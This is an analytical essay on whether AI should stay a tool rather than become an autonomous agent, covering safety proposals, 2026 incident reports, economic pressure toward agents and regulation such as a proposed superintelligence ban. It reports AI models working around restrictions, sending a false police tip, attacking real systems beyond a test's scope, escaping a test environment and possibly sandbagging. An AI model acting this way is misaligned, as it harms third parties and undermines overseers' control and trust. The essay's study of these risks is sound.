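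Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next to reach some goal, following the answer and reporting what happened. The researchers would rely on security, law and the system's own safeguards to prevent this.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a check on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the risk was too high. The limit on acceptable risk would have to be very strict. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of serious harm each day would be about 63 percent.

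In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues review recent products and argue that more risks arise as people give up more control to an agent. They oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk, depending on the task and on what the people involved actually do. By this standard, the health ministry could have its vaccination agent, as long as people kept some control over it and it could use only the ordering system and the email accounts. The argument is therefore a good reason to limit agents but a weaker reason to ban them all.

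### When the adviser is much smarter than the user

In a June 2012 reply to Karnofsky on LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that a tool powerful enough to matter would share many of an agent's difficulties, including deciding what to tell the user. Google Maps can show just a route and a travel time because everyone knows what driving is and which facts about a trip matter. A plan to rid a country of a disease might have millions of consequences. To pick out the few that people would want to be warned about, the software would need a good model of what people care about. Building such a model is also a large part of making an agent safe.

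A powerful search can also produce dangerous advice without any harmful aim. Suppose a program compares 100,000 vaccination plans, and 100 of them have a serious flaw that the ministry's reviewers wouldn't notice, such as a missing safety check. Skipping the check saves money, so these plans look unusually good. If the program shows the ministry the ten best-looking plans, most of them could be flawed, even though only one plan in a thousand was. Searching more plans would make the problem worse unless the reviewers also became better at spotting flaws.

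When Yudkowsky wrote, no language model could list a plan's likely side effects in plain English. Models that can do this have made part of his problem easier, since they have learned a great deal about what people care about. But the user still has to trust that the list is complete and honest, and a model can do worse work than it is capable of without disclosing it. The objection applies most strongly to a general adviser far more capable than its users. It applies much less to a proof checker or a routing program, because people can specify exactly what these should do and check the result.

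### Would human approval have stopped the 2026 incidents?

Agents in 2026 did things their developers hadn't intended, and these cases allow a rough test of how much it would help if a person had to approve every step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of such actions by its model Claude, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The test can only be rough because Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organizations involved.

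| What Claude did | Would approval of each step have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Almost certainly, if the reviewer read the form |
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Probably, if the reviewer understood the commands |
| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | Perhaps, but a reviewer who wanted the data might have agreed |
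| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-page tool | Probably not, since a short link looks harmless |

In the clearest case, on July 18, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody at Anthropic noticed and reported it for about two months.

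Any sensible person who read that tip would have refused to send it, but nobody read it because the exercise was meant to run many tasks automatically. A rule that a person must approve every step would have prevented the false tip mainly by making such exercises too slow to run.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier ones that involved hacking. In one series of tests, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. A reviewer approving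 each step would have had to know which computers belonged to the test, and keep checking through a long series of technical commands, to prevent this.

These incidents don't show a hidden harmful aim. In a September assessment of other hacking incidents, Anthropic found that its models kept working on their assigned exercises, apart from some attempts to abandon them. The models didn't try to hide the evidence or work with other agents. But when researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. An agent can therefore do damage by pursuing its assigned goal with too little regard for others. Anthropic thought this behavior was unlikely when nobody had asked for a cyberattack. The false tip was far less serious, but it came from an ordinary task on the web.

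A routing program or a proof checker could not have done any of these things. An assistant could have written the tip, but a person would have had to send it.

### Many agents at once

Some dangers appear only when there are several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) examines why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but performance improved when the researchers named one agent as safety lead or had a coordinating agent publish a safety specification.

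Research on process loss shows that human groups have the same weakness, so replacing the agents with people wouldn't remove it. A ministry might expect its lawyers to check a plan for dangers, while the lawyers assume the doctors have done so. Giving one member clear responsibility for safety worked for agents and would also be easy for a human group to do, though the study didn't test it on people.

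The other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026), used four simulated settings in which users shared a limited resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This counts against Aguirre's suggestion in *Keep the Future Human* that everyone should have a loyal AI assistant that puts its user's interests first. If ten towns draw water from the same river, ten loyal assistants might each recommend taking a little more. But the result may not apply to assistants, because people who have to approve their advice can meet and agree on a limit. A single system that serves everyone would also give a great deal of power to whoever controls it.

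### Low risk because of limited ability

The evidence from 2026 so far doesn't suggest that current agents are close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded in August that its models posed a low risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. In METR's October review of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made the same best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

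The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but the reviewers say the company removed nothing and didn't change their conclusions.

If limited ability keeps agents safe, they will become less safe as they improve, unless safeguards improve too. Of the four conditions, METR's judgment rests mostly on planning and access, and much less on confidence about aims or about stopping a system in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern in its contents list, which rates severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" but rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it.

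The margin may already be shrinking. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

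The best current argument for narrow tools is probably that their safety doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's monitoring. A program that can only predict protein structures will never be able to plan an escape, however accurate it becomes. Assistants don't have this advantage, because a newer assistant usually runs on the same improved model as a newer agent. Aguirre would allow a system some autonomy if its makers could estimate the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do for aircraft. METR's review suggests that nobody can do this yet for the most capable agents.

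### Maven and the school in Minab

Other dangers don't require an AI system to have its own aim. The most serious recent example comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The US military used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

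Press reports that cite US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

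If that is right, Maven is a tool by Karnofsky's test. The strike still can't be blamed on AI with any confidence, because outdated information has led to deadly strikes without it. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used old maps to locate a different building.

Such a tool does change the pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Checking each for half an hour would have taken 500 hours of work. The military may have done much of that work before the war began, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But when software can suggest targets faster than people can check them, commanders have to choose between slowing down and approving some without a real check. The law may still require a human decision, but the person who makes it may know little more than what is on the screen.

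The same thing could happen in a ministry that approves hundreds of AI-drafted plans a day. The controlled trials found that people often miss an assistant's mistakes even when they have time to look, and they may lose the skills needed to notice them. A rule that counts approvals therefore provides little safety. A better rule would limit the number of decisions per reviewer and require inserting known mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch.

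### Misuse grows with the benefits

Deliberate misuse doesn't depend on agents either. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to favor toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of these molecules, and making them would have been much harder than designing them. But the program was the kind of narrow tool supporters want more of, and its users made it dangerous by changing what it selected for.

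General assistants can help with more of the steps. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic put strong biological safeguards on its models because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials." These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than without it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

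Uplift is the augmentation of people who intend harm. This creates a tension in the proposal, because AI tools that make people better at designing vaccines are likely to make them better at designing pathogens too. If groups with tools could match autonomous agents at designing vaccines, they probably wouldn't be far behind at designing pathogens. Supporters can fairly answer that agents would be more dangerous, since an attacker with an agent needs fewer skills and fewer accomplices. Aguirre also wants to keep the most dangerous systems from public release, because users can usually remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy of it.

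AI also doesn't need autonomy to persuade people. Aguirre expects companies to use AI to make content that a particular person will find compulsive, and to build advertising into the assistants people rely on for information. Criminals can use the same technology to impersonate a relative or an official. If everyone on the vaccination team uses an assistant whose owner profits from one supplier, the whole team may come to favor that supplier.

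### Who controls the tools

Tools could also concentrate power. Historically, a ruler who wanted to seize control illegally needed thousands of soldiers, clerks and police officers, any of whom could refuse. If software does some of their work, fewer people are in a position to refuse. An obedient tool may be more dangerous in this respect than a system trained to refuse illegal orders, so the safety of human control depends on who has it.

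Banning the most powerful AI systems would remove the ones most worth competing for, but it wouldn't determine who owns the rest. Aguirre thinks releasing models openly would do little to spread power and would make them harder to keep safe. He prefers public or nonprofit developers, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. These measures all depend on governments being willing to use them, and some governments would prefer to keep the power themselves.

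People could also lose influence gradually, without a coup or a rogue system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If machines take over more of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want, even if every machine does what its owner asks.

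Keeping AI as a tool should slow this down, because someone still has to direct each tool, but it wouldn't prevent it. Aguirre expects large job losses over a period of years even without AGI. If one person with good software can do the work of ten, nine people may lose their bargaining power even though a human still controls every step. Much depends on whether the collective in the proposal means most of the public or a few well-equipped experts.

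### Is the added safety worth the delay?

Waiting has dangers too. Suppose limiting AI to tools delays its largest benefits by T years, and each of those years carries a probability r of some other catastrophe that more powerful AI would have prevented. The delay then adds a risk of about r × T. By this measure, the proposal is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

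If r = 0.1 percent and T = 20 years, the added risk is 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points. If autonomous AI would have carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the proposal halves it, the gain is 5 points and the delay is worth it. If the risk was only 1 percent, even removing it would not offset the 2 points added by the delay.

The value of r has some support. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances over the next century of disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. His figures for everything except AI add up to about 9 percent, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. But r should include only disasters that more powerful AI would prevent and people with tools would not. Much of Ord's total comes from engineered pandemics, which agents could make either more or less likely. The true r could therefore be far below 0.1 percent, and if agents create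 more of these dangers than they prevent, the delay reduces risk.

The calculation also leaves out people who would die of ordinary diseases during the 20-year delay. About 60 million people die each year. If autonomous AI would have prevented a third of those deaths throughout the delay, 400 million more people would die, about 5 percent of the world's population. Someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore want the proposal to lower the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points instead of 2. Someone who also counts future generations would give the extra 5 points much less weight, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a delay in medicine would not. The estimate of a third is probably too high for the early years, because new drugs take years to test and deliver.

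A delay also achieves little if people build the same dangerous system at the end of it. The proposal has to reduce risk over the whole period, so it needs either lasting limits or enough progress in safety research during the 20 years.

The most disputed input is how much AI risk the proposal would remove. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10 percent. Others consider the chance negligible, and there are no past cases to settle the question. Even people who agree on the size of the risk can disagree about how much of it the proposal would remove, which depends partly on whether companies and governments would obey its limits.

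## Would people keep AI as a tool?

A limit on AI reduces danger only as long as people keep to it, and people have reasons to use agents instead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous independent AI writer Gwern argues that agents will win customers from tools because they act without waiting for anyone's approval. Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to study and what to try.

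### The cost of waiting for a person

People usually want advice only as a step toward a result. As Gwern points out, a driver who uses a navigation app would rather arrive without driving, and an investor would rather have a profit than an excellent tip that is out of date within microseconds. A company that sells the result therefore has an advantage over one that sells the advice. How large an advantage depends a lot on how much time is lost when a person has to act on the advice.

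Suppose people must do a share h of a job, measured by how long it took before machines helped, and machines do the rest s times as fast. The whole job then goes

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

times as fast. If people do 20 percent and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, the total speed-up is about 4.8. Infinitely fast machines would only raise it to 5. Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

| Share people must do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
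|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, an agent that does a whole job alone is about 21 times as fast as a team in which people do 20 percent of the work and AI does the rest. If AI is only ten times as fast, the agent is less than three times as fast as the team. So as AI gets faster, teams fall further behind agents, even if the people work as well as ever. To reach half the speed of the agent in the first example, the team would have to cut people's share to about 1 percent, or 36 seconds of work for each hour the job used to take.

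Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess," where people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, they increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and now they mainly prepare openings. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so few jobs will follow this pattern as closely.

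The delay matters most when an opponent can act while a person is still deciding. In high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the delay before each trade, speeding up the program can at most halve that delay. In cyber defense, if an attacking program needs ten minutes to spread from one computer to the rest of a hospital's network and an analyst takes half an hour to approve disconnecting the first computer, the defense fails however good its software is. In war, Gwern argues, the US Air Force's shortage of drone pilots was slowly reducing human control to a formality. By 2019, according to the essay, the Pentagon had gone from insisting it would never use fully autonomous drones to discussing weapons whose actions people could only audit afterward.

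Speed matters much less when the rest of the work is slow, as it often is in public institutions. Suppose a ministry takes 40 days to plan a vaccination campaign and 56 days to carry it out. A team that plans 4.8 times as fast would finish the whole campaign in about 64 days, and an agent that plans 100 times as fast would finish it in about 56. Those eight days would matter in an outbreak, but they shorten the campaign by only about an eighth, even though the agent plans about 21 times as fast as the team.

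Even in the fast cases, people can approve rules in advance instead of approving each action. The hospital could decide that its software may disconnect any computer that shows certain signs of attack, and a trading firm could cap how much its program may buy. This does not fit Karnofsky's version of the proposal, in which a person takes the last step, but it may still fit Aguirre's, because the software can stay narrow.

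The evidence since 2025 mostly supports Gwern on speed and cost. Forecasting bots answer questions for a dollar or two, and OpenAI's model produced most of its October mathematics from single prompts. But Gwern expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse." Agents were still considerably worse at open-ended research in 2026, when reviewers rejected both papers Kirgis's agents wrote.

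### Do agents also think better?

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some observations are far more informative than others. Suppose researchers want to find the temperature at which a vaccine spoils, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius, to within a tenth of a degree. They would need about 1,000 tests if they tried evenly spaced temperatures, but only ten if they tested the middle of the remaining range each time.

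A person could choose those ten tests just as well, and approving each would take little effort. But training an AI system involves too many choices for anyone to approve one by one, including which examples to train on, how long to compute on each and what to try next. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

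Developers now train language models in a similar way, on problems with checkable answers. AI also helps build better AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. But when Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method by themselves, their methods fell well short of the human one, so AI may be speeding up research that people still direct.

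All this is good evidence that learning by acting makes a system more intelligent, but it doesn't show that the finished system has to act freely. AlphaGo is one of Aguirre's examples of an acceptable AI system, and a developer can train a model by trial and error and then restrict it to returning proofs.

The training could make such a limit harder to keep, though. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Such cases show that models can take initiative nobody asked for, but not how often they do.

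Gwern also offers a proof, which the essay calls trivial, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can by not acting when action wouldn't help. This holds only if the agent recognizes when not to act. Agents sometimes don't, as when Claude gave a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an employer might reasonably prefer a slightly less capable system that can't make that kind of mistake.

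### How much people already delegate

Anthropic regularly publishes data on how people use Claude, sorting conversations into five types. It counts two as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or hands over a task and then asks for changes, such as a more casual tone. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which the user learns something, works through a task step by step with Claude, or gets Claude's feedback on their own work.

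Chat data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, show no steady shift toward delegation. Augmentation made up 57 percent of use in January 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people handed over complete tasks had risen from 27 to 39 percent, and that automation had overtaken augmentation by about 49 percent to 47. But by November 2025, Anthropic found augmentation ahead again, at 52 percent to 45. It was 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

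Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a shift toward long tasks outside the chat window, in Claude Code, a product that lets the model write and run programs, and Cowork, which brings similar abilities to other office work. When people produced a blog post or article, the median session had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

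Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 for no autonomy to 5 for extreme autonomy. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code also uses Anthropic's most capable models more often, but among sessions that used the mid-sized model Sonnet, the difference was still 0.26 points. A product's design therefore seems to affect how much people delegate, apart from how capable the model is. But people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason.

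These numbers don't directly measure whether people use AI as a tool or as an agent. Someone who asks for a translation and then reads it is using a tool by Karnofsky's test, but Anthropic counts the request as automation. The transcripts can't show whether anyone checked an answer before acting on it. They also cover only one company's products, and the mix of users changes. The many casual users who joined in early 2026, for example, could have moved the averages even if nobody changed their habits.

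Counting conversations can also understate how much of the work agents do. Suppose half of all sessions are chats, and in the other half people delegate a long task. If the AI does ten times as much work in a delegated session as in a chat, delegated sessions account for 91 percent of the work. Companies that build Claude into their own software mostly use it in automated ways, and PPC Land names automated trading as a growing use, with people largely absent from individual interactions.

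Users want both to work with AI and to have it take over tedious tasks. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular users to their recent sessions. Asked what they hoped for from an economy shaped by AI, over half described working with AI in a job that still felt meaningful, and just over half hoped it would automate the tedious parts. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The public may feel differently, since these are committed users and about 30 percent of them have computing and mathematical jobs. But few of these users seem to want a rule that a person must approve every step of the tedious work.

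### Caps, licenses and bans

If customers and competitors push companies toward agents, keeping AI as a tool will require regulation. Aguirre would use three main measures: a cap on computing power, stricter liability, and licensing based on risk. A cap works because the most capable general models take enormous numbers of advanced chips to train and run. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a government program to develop security mechanisms built into the chips, and another to prove mathematically that a system has features such as a working off switch. He expects a large AI industry to survive the cap, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialized.

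A fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs eight times the permitted amount today will fit under the cap in three years. Liability and licensing can partly make up for this. If developers had to pay for any harm their systems caused, even when no one could prove carelessness, their insurers would have a reason to prefer systems with predictable behavior. A licensing agency could judge a system by what it can do and change its tests as methods improve.

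Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much harsher rules in September 2026, in a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a level that GPT-4 had passed in 2023 by outside estimates. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

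The bill also lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's critique points out that, by the sponsors' own description, today's leading models can already do both. Because the traits concern what a system can do rather than who approves its actions, a model that could automate AI research would be illegal even if a person checked every step. The bill would therefore ban some of the most capable tools along with the agents.

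*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Some people who want regulation also oppose it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects a permanent ban by one country, though he has long called for an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which might attract some Republicans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a bill for a ban in Britain as well.

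In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted a way to slow down, which is a weaker request than permanently limiting AI to tools. A slower pace could still help the proposal, because s in the speed-up formula would rise more slowly, and so would the speed lost by keeping people involved. It would also give researchers time to learn which agents people can safely trust, which might lead to more agents in the end.

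### An assistant in a loop

If a law allowed AI assistants but banned autonomous agents, a programmer could get around it with a few dozen lines of code that repeatedly prompt the assistant for the next action, carry it out and return the result. The model itself would be unchanged, so a regulator who examined only the model couldn't tell whether it was a tool or part of an agent.

The regulator could instead watch how people use the model. The company that runs it can see hundreds of requests arriving in quick succession, each containing the result of the last. But a harmless program that translates a long novel chapter by chapter would look much the same. If people can download the model and run it on their own computers, no company sees the requests.

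Another possibility is to control what the loop can reach. Banks, laboratories and cloud-computing companies could refuse an order from software unless a named person had approved it. This would put the check close to where harm would occur, and it would work whatever model the software used. But the regulator would have to make sure reviewers had time to examine the orders, as with any rule based on counting approvals.

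Finally, the regulator could build the best loop it can, run the model in it and judge the result. An early official summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, fits this approach because it covers a system that has the banned abilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. This closes the loophole but has a serious drawback, because any assistant good enough to make a dangerous agent would count as one, even if its users had only ever asked it to edit letters.

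Narrow tools largely avoid the problem, because a routing program run in a loop just produces more routes. Limits on generality and intelligence are so much easier to enforce than a rule about who takes the last step. But they would take away the most capable general assistants, which many supporters want to give to groups. Aguirre suggests replacing some of that ability by combining narrower parts into a larger system that people can monitor. The loophole would return if someone could write a program to do the people's part.

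### Competition against choice

Competition could end restraint even if no one is reckless. Suppose two companies both keep people in charge of every step, and one finds that it could halve its prices by dropping this rule. It may prefer that both companies keep the rule, but it would gain customers by dropping it first and lose them if its competitor did so. A law that binds both companies would solve this problem, which may be one reason the heads of several AI companies have asked for more oversight. President Trump has resisted more oversight, and no authority could enforce such a law between countries. The LessWrong post *AGI isn't just a technology* agrees with Gwern and calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of building full agents.

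The economist David Autor and James Manyika, an executive at Google, think people have more choice than this. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), an essay in *The Atlantic*, they distinguish automation, which replaces a person's expertise, from collaboration, which needs it. An automation tool such as an automatic transmission must work almost every time to be useful, while a collaboration tool such as a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible. They argue that AI will either automate or collaborate in any one task, depending on how people design and use it.

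Autor and Manyika's best examples come from aviation. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off. The crew, startled and out of practice at flying by hand, faced a confusing stream of warnings, and the plane crashed. A head-up display instead shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tires when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems. If so, airlines have a commercial reason to keep the pilot involved, with no need for a ban.

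Companies that automate too early can also lose money and fall behind competitors. General Motors opened a highly automated factory in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984. Its robots tried to put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and spray-painted each other, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

This is a good argument for collaboration while machines are unreliable, but it gets weaker as they improve. Autor and Manyika accept that, and expect AI to take over some medical tasks and perhaps all driving. They want both automation and collaboration. In August 2025 they wrote that AI probably wouldn't be ready to replace experts for most of the next decade, which already looks doubtful in mathematics. One of their main pieces of evidence, Zöller's study of medical diagnosis, is also weaker than they suggest. They say doctors in the study reviewed the AI's suggestions, but the doctors never saw them.

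Others also doubt that agents must win out over tools. Gwern's own reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will come out ahead economically despite the benefits of agency. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes writers who argue that policymakers are "among the central live players" in deciding how people and machines divide the work. Governments already influence this division through licensing, taxes and what they buy. A health ministry that bought only software with a real role for its doctors would give companies a reason to make such software.

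Market rewards of this kind are unlikely to restrain rival armies, so Aguirre appeals to their self-interest. He argues that if nobody can control a superintelligence, a race between the United States and China only decides which country loses control to it first. This should persuade a government that shares his view, but one that expects to keep control will see a reason to hurry. Each government may also be unsure what the other believes.

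Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls, and compare their proposed prison terms of up to 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is partly helpful because nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, and the most capable AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors might also be able to track. But a thief could copy a trained model onto a disk, which is impossible with a bomb, so inspectors would have to find the chips before the training finished.
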